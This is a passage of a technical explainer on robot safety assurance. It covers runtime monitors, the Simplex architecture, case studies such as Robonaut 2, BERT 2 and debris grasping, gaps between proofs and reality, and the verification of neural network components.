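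However, the printed rules could still let the robot drive while its arm is unfolding. If an arm movement starts just before a request to drive, the arm may still be close enough to its folded position to pass the check. Also requiring that no arm movement is in progress would prevent this.

Paltrinieri and Ferrando also measured how much filtering slows execution, using millions of very short computing tasks run one at a time. The median run took 6.5 times as long with the monitor. With a single pair of programs exchanging tasks, the monitor typically added 5 to 8 milliseconds per task. In the largest configuration, it added about 20 milliseconds per task, so 400 tasks took 8.8 seconds instead of 0.9. The oracle approved every message without evaluating a property, so a real check could take longer.

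A 20-millisecond delay hardly matters in a drive that lasts a minute. It matters more between detecting an obstacle and braking, because the patrol robot would travel another centimetre and had only 4 cm to spare. The effect on a fast robot arm would be greater. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation of 0.236 m, before sensor allowances, for an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s and reacts in 4 milliseconds. Another 20 milliseconds would raise this to about 0.37 m.

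### Simplex and the moment to switch

When a monitor overrides a robot's main controller, it needs a trustworthy controller to take over. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the robot, and a simple, trusted controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, Scott and Perez, 2024) lists this 1990s design among the roots of runtime verification. Engineers can concentrate their proofs on the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. Safe-ROS has the same structure, with a simple controller that can only stop the robot.

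The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. If R is the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the robot safe, and Δ is the longest delay before it takes effect, the monitor must switch whenever the complex controller could take the robot out of R within Δ.

The patrol robot needs 6 cm to brake, so R contains the states with at least 6 cm of clear floor ahead. The monitor has to act earlier, while at least 16 cm remains, the full stopping distance from the worked argument. The calculation assumes that the complex controller never drives faster than 0.5 m/s, so the motors or another trusted program should enforce that limit.

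False alarms complicate the choice of threshold. If one lidar scan in 100,000 shows an obstacle that isn't there, a robot that scans ten times a second will stop needlessly about every three hours. Requiring three scans in a row to show an obstacle would remove most of these stops if the errors were isolated. But it would also delay a genuine stop by 0.2 seconds, during which the robot would travel 10 cm, so the stopping distance would grow to 26 cm. The threshold would then have to rise from 20 cm to at least 26 cm, which would trigger more stops in narrow aisles.

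A graded response can reduce the disruption. In *Toward safe separation distance monitoring from RGB-D sensors in human-robot interaction* (2018), a small humanoid robot slowed down when a person's wrist came within 41 cm of its hand, stopped at 26 cm and resumed when the person withdrew. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, blame unnecessary halts on conservative assumptions, such as that a person moves at constant speed. Their controllers use the person's measured acceleration to predict how close the person and robot will come during a stop. More accurate predictions may prevent some stops, but they make the trusted part of the system more complex.

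A monitor that can stop the robot is a safety function and needs its own evidence of reliability. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) finds that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 links separation monitoring to functional safety more explicitly than the earlier guidance.

### Robonaut 2 and R2U2

A cautious safety check kept interrupting the work of Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. The robot's leg joints contain springs, and its controller calculates the force on a joint from how far the spring has twisted. After the robot reached the station, its joint position sensors sometimes started up with an error of about 120 degrees. The controller calculated a dangerous force from these wrong readings and froze the robot until staff on the ground found the cause.

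Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, adapted a monitor called R2U2 to identify which of a joint's two position sensors had failed. No extra hardware would be launched for the monitor, so it had to fit into the spare space on the programmable chip that controls the knee. It increased use of the chip's logic from 51.2% to 79.81%, and the number of memory blocks in use from 2 to 27 out of 32. R2U2 runs beside the joint controller without delaying its messages, so adding it did not slow the response.

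R2U2's logic requires a time limit on every "always" and "eventually", so the monitor is guaranteed to reach a verdict, though it may have to wait. For example, it cannot confirm that a fault lasts for three time steps until those steps have passed.

The team based the first rule on an engineer's description of the fault. The rule compared both position sensors with a third sensor on the motor, the encoder, and identified the one that disagreed as faulty. Then a Robonaut on Earth developed the same fault, and the recording showed the encoder jumping to an impossible 998 radians. The revised rule identifies the faulty sensor as the one whose reading moves to a different part of the joint's range when the encoder jumps. When the team replayed recordings through the real hardware, the monitor detected the fault and raised no false alarms during normal operation. This is good evidence that the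 monitor can detect the known fault, but weaker evidence that it can detect others, because the team had used recordings of that fault to revise the rule. The tests took place on hardware borrowed from NASA, not in orbit.

Kempa and colleagues also used a solver to confirm that their rules were not true in every possible case. That check would not catch a rule that refers to the wrong sensor. As printed, the rule for a fault in the second sensor tests whether the first sensor has moved, so it would miss the fault it is meant to detect. This is probably a misprint, since the replay succeeded, but a monitor's formulas need the same review as any other requirement.

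### Copilot and the correctness of the monitor

Copilot is a language that NASA uses to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) explains it with a thermostat. The programmer describes a stream of temperature readings, averages the last five, and names one function to call when the average falls below 18 °C and another to call when it rises above 21 °C. Averaging reduces noise but slows the reaction. If the temperature suddenly fell from 20 to 10 °C, the heating would come on only after the second cold reading.

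Copilot translates the description into C code that uses a fixed amount of memory and contains no loops, which suits small flight computers. Galois, a software company that helped develop Copilot, reports using it in test flights of an uncrewed NASA aircraft to detect failures of the pitot tubes, which measure airspeed. Ogma can also generate monitors from FRET requirements, so engineers can use the same English sentence for a proof before deployment and a monitor afterwards.

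A faulty translation could produce a monitor that misses violations. The tool CopilotVerifier therefore checks each translation separately. It tries to prove that, for any input, the C program and the Copilot description call the same functions with the same values at every time step. When Scott and colleagues ran it on Copilot's test examples, they found unsafe uses of memory and several cases of incorrect code. In one, the C version of a function that gives the sign of a number returned 1 instead of 0 when the number was zero. Copilot's developers have fixed these errors.

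The description itself still needs review. If a programmer swapped the two temperature limits, CopilotVerifier would confirm a perfect translation of a useless thermostat.

### When stopping is unsafe

A safe state is one in which the robot can remain without causing unacceptable harm. Some robots can't reach a safe state just by stopping, since a drone that cuts its motors in flight will fall. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a project on drones that inspect underground mines, where GPS does not work. If such a drone loses its signal, it has to retrace its path and land. It could still hit a wall on the way back or, in the worst case, start a fire, so its designers need evidence for the return flight as well as for the decision to begin it.

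If a robot in a nuclear store stops beside a strong radiation source, the radiation may damage it and make it dangerous to retrieve. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) simulates a rover that must abandon its mission and return to the entrance if the radiation at a waypoint is too high. The inspection robot with the Emergency Retrieval mode instead waits where it is. Returning reduces the dose to the robot and its rescuers, but it relies on navigation software that may be faulty.

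The patrol robot could use both responses. It would drive to the door if radiation is high but the lidar and position estimate seem sound, and stop if either of those has failed. The designers would then have to verify how the robot chooses between the two responses, including what it does if the lidar fails halfway to the door. IEEE 7009, a 2024 standard on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems, addresses this kind of problem.

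### Monitoring records in the assurance case

After deployment, the operator can use the robot's log to replace some of the estimates in the safety case with measurements. The earlier estimate of one burst drum in 1,000 years, exactly at ONR's focus level, was based on the patrol robot coming too close to a drum 100 times a year. If the log showed 200 close approaches in the first year, the estimated frequency would double to one burst drum in 500 years, and the operator would have to consider further improvements.

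The same log provides evidence about the stop program. If all 200 stops succeeded, the operator could claim with 95% confidence that the program fails in fewer than about 1 in 67 encounters. Supporting a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take 15 years without a failure, at 200 encounters a year. The log therefore has to record how often the robot came too close as well as how often it failed to stop.

A monitor that relies on the robot's own lidar misses whatever the lidar misses. If the lidar cannot detect a glossy black drum, the log will contain neither a warning nor a violation when the robot hits it. A separate record from the bumper switch would reveal the error by showing a contact with no warning before it.

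Luckcuck and colleagues note that monitors can reduce the problems caused by differences between a model and the real world, but cannot guarantee a robot's behaviour in advance. If every recorded stop took place on a dry floor, the log is not evidence that the robot can stop in time on a wet one. If a pipe leaks, a monitor may detect that the robot is taking too long to stop, but the operator's only earlier evidence that it can stop in time will be the braking trials.

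## Why can a verified robot still behave unsafely?

A proof about a robot applies to a model of the robot and holds only under stated conditions. The real robot can still behave unsafely if a requirement is wrong or missing, the model leaves out something relevant, an assumption about the environment is false, the code or tools differ from the model, or something changes after verification.

### Five sources of the gap

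Engineers may verify the wrong requirement or omit a necessary one. Suppose the patrol robot must halt whenever an obstacle is too close, but no requirement covers where it may halt. If an obstacle appears while the robot is leaving the store, the robot halts in the doorway, as proved, and the shielded door can't close.

A model may also omit something that matters. To keep the number of states small, an engineer might divide the floor into one-metre squares and define a collision as the robot and a drum occupying the same square. The model checker finds no collisions, but a real drum sticks out a few centimetres into the next square, and the robot scrapes it while driving through.

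Even with a good model, the program on the robot may behave differently. Dafny treats decimal numbers as exact, but a robot's computer normally uses floating-point numbers. These include NaN ("not a number"), a value some sensor software reports when a measurement is invalid. Checking whether NaN is less than or greater than another number always returns false.

This could break the earlier routine, which finds the smallest lidar reading by keeping the smaller of the stored value and each new one. If the first reading in a scan is NaN, no later reading counts as smaller, so the routine returns NaN. The stop program then checks whether NaN is below 20 cm. That comparison is false, so the robot keeps driving even though another beam has measured 10 cm.

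Finally, a change after verification can invalidate the safety argument without affecting the proof. In the worked argument, the patrol robot drives at 0.5 m/s, orders a halt for obstacles within 20 cm and needs 16 cm to stop. Suppose the operator raises the speed to 0.7 m/s to finish patrols sooner. The stop program hasn't changed, so its proof still succeeds. But the robot now travels 7 cm between scans, 7 cm while the program and motors react, and about 12 cm while braking. It needs about 26 cm to stop, so it hits the obstacle.

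### A wet floor

A false assumption about the environment can have a large effect even when the software works perfectly. Consider a heavier robot that carries drums. If it drives at speed v and brakes with a constant deceleration a, its braking distance is:

d = v² / (2a)

A robot that moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at 0.5 m/s² stops in 0.5²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.25 m. Engineers could prove that it never hits a fixed obstacle if it always starts braking with at least 0.25 m of clear floor ahead.

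Now a pipe leaks, and the wet floor cuts the deceleration to 0.2 m/s². The braking distance grows to 0.25/0.4 = 0.625 m. After 0.25 m, when the robot should have come to rest, its speed is:

√(0.5² − 2 × 0.2 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39 m/s

The robot hits the obstacle at more than three-quarters of its original speed. The theorem is still true, because it applies only to floors that allow a deceleration of at least 0.5 m/s².

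The engineers could instead base the proof on the wet floor. The robot would then have to start braking 0.625 m from an obstacle or drive no faster than about 0.31 m/s, which would make each journey take about 60% longer. Spilled oil could reduce the deceleration further, so someone has to decide how slippery a floor the proof should cover and who will keep the real floor within that limit.

### Grasping space debris

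In a study of a robot arm for removing space debris, a physical testbed exposed problems with two requirements that had seemed satisfactory in simulation. Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues verified software that lets a service spacecraft grip the nozzle of an old rocket motor and pull it closer (*Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal*, 2022). A depth camera measures points on the target's surface, and one program removes background points and noise. Another divides the nozzle into smooth patches and chooses the best place to grip.

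The software was almost complete before verification began. The team drew a diagram of the system's parts, separated image processing from the choice of grip, and wrote 20 requirements in FRET. Eighteen are more detailed than the other two, which cover the whole system: the spacecraft must grasp the target at the best grasping point and draw it closer, and it must not collide with the target.

The team then modelled the two programs in Dafny and reported proofs of five requirements. For example, the filtered point cloud is never empty, and the program raises a flag if it finds no possible grip. Dafny completed all the proofs automatically. As with Safe-ROS, the proofs are about a handwritten model rather than the real program, which is in Python. The team also had to write simplified versions of the Python library functions it uses.

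A successful proof can establish less than a reader expects. For example, one program was required to generate "several" candidate grips, but the formal version of that requirement was only that the number of grips be at least zero. An empty list meets this condition, so proving it doesn't show that the program generates any grips.

The other detail is in the filter that removes points beyond a set distance. To prove that its output is never empty, the team added a rule to the model that returns the original point cloud if the filter would remove every point. If the Python filter has the same rule, the next program can receive only background points that should have been removed, and the robot may plan a grip on the wrong surface. Without the rule, the Python filter differs from the model, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

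The team used ROSMonitoring to generate runtime monitors for eight requirements, including one that Dafny had also covered. The monitors read log files after each run, so they could not intervene. One monitor checked that the camera's point cloud was not empty, an assumption used in the Dafny proofs.

The team tested the system in a weightless simulation, with a 500 kg spacecraft and a 9 kg target, and on a testbed with two robot arms. One arm did the grasping. The other held the target and could reproduce the way a weightless object moves when something pushes it. All the monitored requirements held in simulation, but the testbed initially violated two of them:

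| Requirement | Original value | What happened on the testbed | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance the arm pulls the target | 0.3 to 0.5 m | The arm's safety mode allowed only a shorter pull | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
| Gripping force | 180 N | 180 N was the gripper's maximum, and it could not always reach it | 100 to 180 N |

(The paper's text gives the pulling distances in centimetres, but its table of requirements gives metres, which fits the size of the arm.)

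These were faults in the requirements, and the simulation did not reveal them because the simulated hardware lacked the real limits. The new ranges came from experiments and what similar systems had done, which is reasonable for a prototype. But if engineers relax a requirement until the robot meets it, meeting it is weak evidence of safety unless they also show that the new value is sufficient. For an actual mission, someone would have to show that 100 N can hold a real motor in orbit.

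The team also injected one fault by reducing the gripping force to 40 N. The target slipped out of the gripper during the pull, and the monitors for force and pulling distance both reported violations. This confirms that the monitors can detect a weak grip, but testing one fault does not show how many others they would miss.

Some conditions held only because of how the team set up the tests. The target must be motionless before the arm touches it, and the team ensured this by never giving the target any initial movement. Real debris may tumble, and Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system would need a way to determine whether the target is still.

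### BERT 2 and the table leg

Disagreement between methods can reveal which model is wrong. In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) check the same requirement by model checking, simulation and physical experiment. They investigate any disagreement, correct the models and repeat the checks.

BERT 2, a robot with a humanoid upper body, helps a person assemble a table. Researchers studied the moment when it hands over a table leg. BERT 2 should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. At least 95% of handovers had to succeed for use in a factory, while 60% was enough for research.

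The estimates of the success rate changed as follows:

| Check | Handovers that succeed |
|---|---|
| PRISM model with guessed sensor reliability | 99.9995% |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% |
| Real robot with ten volunteers, 100 handovers | 88% |
| Corrected simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% |
| PRISM model with measured sensor failure rates | 99.9995% |
| The same model, with one reading per sensor in each handover | 90.0% |
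| The same model, with dropped legs added | 88.2% |
| The same model, with a software crash added | 88.0% |

The first omission in the PRISM model was that the robot could never drop the leg. The team discovered this when the leg sometimes fell from the robot's hand in simulation. They then tested the real robot, which dropped the leg only three times in 100 attempts to pick it up and carry it, so the simulated grip was much too weak.

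In the experiment with volunteers, 12 of the 100 handovers failed. The robot dropped the leg twice, failed to detect the person's pull seven times and lost track of the hand's position three times. The team used these results to correct the simulator, giving the leg and the robot's joints more realistic physical properties and making some simulated people pull more gently.

Putting the measured sensor failure rates into the PRISM model made almost no difference, because the model let the robot keep reading its sensors for up to 100 seconds. With the original guess of 95% reliability for each sensor, all three are right at the same time in about 86% of readings. If each set of readings were independent, the chance of six failures in a row would be less than one in 100,000. But the robot missed pulls because some people pulled too gently, and another reading a moment later would probably have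 missed them too. The team therefore allowed each sensor only one reading per handover, which matched how they had counted the failures. With dropped legs and the crash included, the calculation becomes:

(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The last factor appeared in the corrected simulation, where the robot's control program crashed in one of the 500 runs because the motion-planning software did not respond in time. The crash never occurred in the 100 physical handovers, and it may not occur on the real robot. But the simulator ran the robot's actual control code, so the team had good reason to take the crash seriously.

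The final agreement between the three figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had tuned the simulator and the PRISM model to the physical results. With 88 successes in 100 handovers, the true success rate could plausibly lie between about 80% and 93%. There is good evidence that the robot missed the factory requirement, because a robot with a 95% success rate would have less than a 1% chance of failing 12 or more times in 100. Eight of the ten volunteers worked or studied in robotics, and all of them had practised, so the rate among ordinary factory workers could be lower.

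Webster and colleagues accept that the experiment alone would have given a similar success rate. The other methods explained the failures and exposed the crash. They also make it possible to estimate the effect of a change before building it. In the corrected model, a pressure sensor that never missed a pull would raise the success rate from 88% to about 95%.

The team checked seven other requirements without trying to make the methods agree. One was that the robot should start at restricted speed, but it exceeded this limit in 20 of 98 physical tests and 63 of 500 simulated ones. Model checking could not have revealed this problem because the PRISM model did not include speed.

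Another requirement was that the robot must not hand over the leg if the person is not ready. No method found a violation, but none of them tested the likeliest cause of one, a sensor that wrongly indicates that the person is ready:

- PRISM gave a probability of 1 that the requirement holds. The model assumed that the sensors never make this mistake.
- The simulation covered the requirement in 53 runs and found no violations. Its check defined "ready" as whatever the sensors reported.
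- The physical experiment provided no evidence, because every volunteer was ready every time.

Different methods corroborate one another only if they do not share the assumption in question. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, a later study by Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, extends the approach to groups of robots. It bases its formal models on simulation data, which makes the models' numbers easier to trace, but any error in the simulator will then affect the formal models too.

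### Bugs at the edges of a proof

Even verified software that never touches the physical world can fail. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems run on several computers that exchange messages, and these three had machine-checked proofs of the actual implementation. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code. Some could crash a server, return wrong results to a user or invalidate what the developers had proved.

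The bugs were where the verified code met something unverified. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes the paper as locating them in the specifications, the supporting tools and the "shim layer", which connects a verified program to the operating system. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. They contrasted this with the known bugs in unverified distributed systems.

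In the same discussion, Jones (2017) objected that this comparison with unverified systems cannot show which method produces the most reliable software for a given amount of effort. His objection is fair, but it does not undermine the finding about where the bugs were.

That finding probably applies to robots, since ROS programs also exchange messages through unverified software. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, lecture notes on the paper, lists wrong assumptions about the operating system, misuse of verification tools, and specifications that are too weak or too strong. Each of these problems has a close equivalent in robots. In Safe-ROS, for example, an unverified Java program turns lidar scans into the agent's beliefs.

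The count of 16 is weak evidence of how many bugs to expect in a robot, because it comes from only three systems, all of them research projects. Robots also have more unverified interfaces, because their sensors, motors and surroundings can all differ from the model. Many of the robot proofs described so far are about handwritten models, so bugs could also remain in the logic that engineers believe they have verified.

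The study suggests where to direct testing. The MIT notes recommend testing specifications and fuzzing interfaces (sending a program many unusual or malformed inputs). For the patrol robot, engineers could send the stop program scans that are empty, repeated, out of order or begin with NaN. These tests would take a few hours of computer time and quickly reveal the error in the smallest-reading routine.

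### Fetzer's argument

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that this kind of gap can never close completely. His article *Program Verification: The Very Idea* distinguishes a program as a mathematical object from a program running on a physical machine. An abstract machine can have an instruction that adds one to a number by definition, so a proof about that machine can rely on it with certainty. But only observation can support the claim that a particular chip adds one whenever it receives the instruction, and the chip might fail next time however often it has worked. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a physical machine runs it.

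Similarly, engineers can calculate the heavier robot's braking distance from a stated deceleration, but the calculation cannot establish that the tyres will achieve that deceleration tomorrow.

The usual reply accepts the logic and disputes how much follows from it. A proof about a robot is conditional:

(the code matches the model) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the robot meets the requirement)

Engineers can check the proof's conditions by testing the code against the model and measuring the braking on the real floor. Because of the proof, they don't have to test the stop program with every possible sequence of messages, so they can concentrate on these conditions, including a single value for the deceleration.

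The reply is a good defence of using proofs, but it does not refute Fetzer. Engineers have to check the conditions by observation, so the conclusion is never more certain than the observations. Testing alone has the same limitation, and British law requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, which is less strict than requiring certainty. A more practical difficulty is that engineers can check only the conditions they have thought of. The BERT 2 team did not know that their model assumed a perfect grip until the simulated robot dropped a table leg.

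### Checking the conditions while the robot works

Three techniques check a model against the robot during operation, but none can detect a wrong requirement. If the patrol robot halts in the doorway, it is doing what the model predicts, so these checks find no mismatch.

#### ModelPlex

ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, works with models that combine a program's decisions with the equations of motion. From a verified model, it derives a condition that compares each measurement with the one before. If every step of a run meets the condition, the model allows that run and the safety proof applies to it. ModelPlex also produces a proof that the condition is correct for the model.

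For the heavier robot, a simplified condition during braking, with measurements 0.1 seconds apart, would be:

new speed ≤ old speed − 0.5 × 0.1

A robot braking from 0.50 m/s must slow to 0.45 m/s by the next measurement. On the wet floor it slows only to 0.48 m/s, so the monitor detects the problem within a tenth of a second. By then the robot has about 0.20 m of clear floor left and needs another 0.58 m to stop, so the warning comes too late for this obstacle unless the robot can steer round it. It would be more useful for the robot to make a short test stop on entering each aisle and slow down wherever the test fails.

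Like the Simplex architecture, ModelPlex can intercept an unsafe command before it reaches the motors and substitute a safe one, but the substitute is safe only while the model of the robot's movement is accurate.

The monitor also depends on its sensors. If the wheels lock on the wet floor, a wheel-rotation sensor will read zero while the robot is still sliding. Because that is below 0.45 m/s, the monitor will detect no problem. An independent measurement of movement, such as one from successive lidar scans, could reveal the slide.

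#### Monitors for assumptions

Angelo Ferrando, Louise Dennis and colleagues proposed a similar check for decision-making agents in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018). Engineers who model-check an agent must describe what its surroundings can do, as the Safe-ROS team did with its verification environment. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues write this description once, as a formal expression of the permitted sequences of events. They generate both the model checker's version of the surroundings and a runtime monitor from it, so the monitor checks the assumptions used in the proof.

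Suppose the patrol robot's engineers verify its agent assuming that a lidar reading always arrives between consecutive waypoint messages. If two waypoints arrive in the store with no reading between them, the monitor reports that the agent is in a situation the model checker never explored. The robot could then stop or hand control to a simpler program.

When an assumption is violated, the proof no longer applies, but the agent might still handle the two waypoints correctly. A strict assumption can therefore cause needless stops. Engineers can repeat the model checking with a more permissive assumption, but this increases the number of states to search.

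If nobody recorded an assumption, no monitor checks it, and a monitor that reads only the robot's messages cannot check the assumption that the lidar detects every drum.

#### Updating a probabilistic model

Field data can also correct the numbers in a probabilistic model. The earlier PRISM example assumed that the patrol robot completes each of four legs with probability 0.99, so that it completes about 96% of its patrols. Suppose the engineers give this estimate the same weight as 100 observed legs, 99 of them successful. In its first month the robot attempts 200 legs and fails on eight. A simple Bayesian update adds the two sets of figures:

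(99 + 192) / (100 + 200) = 0.97

PRISM then recalculates the probability of completing a patrol as 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.885. The predicted failure rate rises from one patrol in 25 to about one in nine, and the operator can decide whether that is acceptable. Xingyu Zhao, Valentin Robu and colleagues developed more cautious methods of this kind in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2019), and demonstrated them with data from underwater vehicles.

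The updated estimate responds slowly to a sudden change. Suppose the robot has completed 990 of 1,000 legs on a dry floor when the pipe leaks, and then fails on four of the next 20. The estimate is now 1,006/1,020, or about 0.986, although the robot is failing on one leg in five. Giving recent data more weight makes the estimate respond faster, but also makes it fluctuate more when nothing has changed.

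An update also cannot add a kind of failure that the model leaves out. The first BERT 2 model, for example, did not include the possibility that the robot would drop a table leg.

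## Can learned components be certified in the same way?

A person wrote the patrol robot's stop program to meet a one-line requirement, but nobody writes a neural network for detecting people in camera images that way. The network is a long calculation with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets using labelled examples. Engineers can prove properties of the finished calculation, but these are usually much narrower than the property a safety case needs.

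### A requirement without a formula

Suppose the operator wants the patrol robot to stop within half a second whenever its camera shows a person:

□ (person_in_view → ◇[0,5] stopped)

The difficulty is defining person_in_view. The programmer could define too_close as a lidar reading below 20 cm, but nobody has a comparable rule that takes the brightness of a million pixels and gives the right answer for someone who is crouching or half hidden by a drum. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) points out that engineers who had such a rule could probably program it directly and would not need AI.

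The training examples therefore act as the specification, and they may differ from what the designer meant. If everyone in the training pictures is standing, the examples do not cover a worker who has collapsed on the floor, although the designer would want the robot to stop for that worker too.

Correcting a mistake is also harder. In a conventional program, an engineer can repair one branch and show that the others are unaffected. Retraining a network to detect people lying down changes its parameters, so it may start to miss people it used to detect. Adelard considers these side effects infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models, so engineers have to repeat the tests after every change.

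### Local robustness

Researchers have concentrated on properties that they can write down. Let f be the network, X a set of possible inputs and ψ a condition on the output. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states the general problem as:

∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x))

The most widely studied case is *local robustness*. It starts from one picture, x₀, whose correct class, c, is known. The network must give the same class to every picture that differs from x₀ by at most a small amount, ε:

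‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε ⇒ class(f(x)) = c

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any one pixel value. If ε is 1/255, each value may change by at most one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A proof covers every combination of such changes, which are too many to test, but it does not cover another photograph of the same person taken from a metre to the left.

A toy network with a single input, the brightness x of a patch, shows how a verifier works. Suppose a positive output means "person":

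output = max(0, x) − 2 × max(0, x − 0.5) − 0.25

Let x₀ be 0.5 and ε be 0.1, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The first term is then at least 0.4, and max(0, x − 0.5) is at most 0.1. Combining these worst cases gives a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. This negative bound doesn't settle whether the property holds, because no single value of x produces both worst cases. The verifier therefore splits the range in two. Between 0.4 and 0.5 the output is at least 0.4 − 0 − 0.25 = 0.15, and between 0.5 and 0.6 it is at least 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.25 = 0.05. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds. In a network with thousands of such terms, the number of pieces can grow until the verifier runs out of time.

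### What the tools were asked to prove in 2025 and 2026

Developers compare their verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Seven tools completed the 2025 round (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 tools and 3,618 tasks on 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN, which combines splitting with sharper bounds than those in the toy example, won both rounds. The networks below appeared in both years.

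| What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Classifies photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | The class stays the same after small changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |
| Recognises objects from an indoor robot's camera (MetaRoom) | 466,000 to 7.4 million | The class stays the same after a tiny camera movement |
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice, each for a range of aircraft states |
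| Acts as a safety certificate for a control system (cersyve) | 1,000 to 4,000 | The system obeys its safety constraint and stays in the safe set, for every state within fixed limits |
| Steers a simulated drone | 275 | The controller is stable within a given region |

A network is in the competition because someone set a problem for it, and tools may have failed to solve that problem in the time allowed. The small networks in the table have the more useful properties. ACAS Xu has five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can write a rule for a whole range of encounters. For networks like this, a proof can be close to what a safety case needs.

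Each proof for the indoor robot covers very little camera movement. One example in the benchmark allows the camera to move 0.01 mm in either direction. The patrol robot drives that far in 20 millionths of a second, and covering one metre of its path would take 50,000 such proofs for a single unchanging scene.

Special training can make robustness easier to prove, but it reduces accuracy. One network listed by Ladner and colleagues, which sorts small photographs into ten classes, classified 83.5% of the test pictures correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer stayed correct under changes of up to 2/255 for only 66.0%. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks, the tool left 5% of 60,000 tasks undecided after up to 1,000 seconds each. Even the ordinary accuracy of these networks would be far too low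 for a function that may fail only once in 1,000 demands.

A second network can make the property more meaningful by generating the pictures. In another benchmark, a generator produces pictures of a vehicle ahead from five numbers, one of which is the vehicle's distance. The verifier checks that the distance estimated from each picture is close to the distance the generator received. This property concerns vehicles and distances instead of pixels, but the result carries over to a real camera only if the generated pictures resemble real ones closely enough.

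The verifiers need evidence too, as in goal G7 of the patrol robot's argument. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one, and some benchmarks exist only to expose faulty verifiers. Rounding can also make results ambiguous. Earlier competitions allowed counterexamples to break the stated limits very slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample, and the judges could have accepted both answers. The 2026 rules no longer allow the input to break its limits. The runner-up that year was vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. An assessor would want to know how they had checked its code.

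### Surrounding the network with a verified function

Engineers can treat a learned component as the Safe-ROS team treated its navigation software, and put a small verified function around it. Suppose a network proposes a speed, v, and a short program limits it before it reaches the motors:

command = max(−0.5, min(v, 0.5))

The command never exceeds 0.5 m/s in either direction, whatever number the network produces, provided the program also rejects NaN. Engineers can retrain the network without repeating this proof, which does not depend on the network's size.

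Adelard accepts this kind of argument if every output within the limits is safe, and it counts physical limits such as an enclosed space. It notes that a random number generator behind the same limits would be equally safe, so the operator must still show that the network does the job better than a conventional program. The limits also reduce what the network can contribute. For example, confining a robot to one aisle makes it easy to keep safe but prevents it from inspecting the next aisle.

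The approach is weaker when the safety function needs to recognise the same things as the network it supervises. It works for a person standing in front of the patrol robot, because the lidar detects an obstacle and the stop program does not need to identify it as human. But a puddle lies below the lidar's scanning plane, so the designers might use one camera network to find puddles, both for planning routes and for triggering a stop. If the network missed a puddle, the route planner and the stop program would both miss it, just as two channels that share a lidar can both miss a drum.

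A second network for the stop function would help only partly because, as with separately written programs, some inputs are hard for both. Suppose 5% of puddles are clear and shallow, each network misses 40% of those, and neither misses any others. Each network then misses 2% of all puddles. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same puddle in 0.04% of cases. But all their mistakes fall on the clear puddles, so the true figure is:

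0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.008, or 0.8%

This is 20 times higher. A moisture sensor under the front bumper would probably fail on different puddles from a camera. However, it would react only when the robot reached the water, so the robot would have to drive slowly.

Designers sometimes propose to monitor the network's own confidence score instead. Adelard warns against treating such scores as probabilities, and says that a monitor based on them has most of the network's assurance problems. The same applies to programs that try to detect inputs unlike the training data, because they too depend on that data. Controlling the surroundings is often easier. The operator could install lamps in the store and use a light meter to stop the robot whenever the room is darker than in the training pictures.

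### York's methods: AMLAS and SACE

Safety sometimes depends on a learned component being right, and the University of York has developed two methods for arguing that it is. One of them, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), deals with the component itself. Engineers first derive the component's safety requirements from the requirements on the whole system. They then justify the data, the training, the tests and finally the installation in the robot. Each stage adds to a GSN argument.

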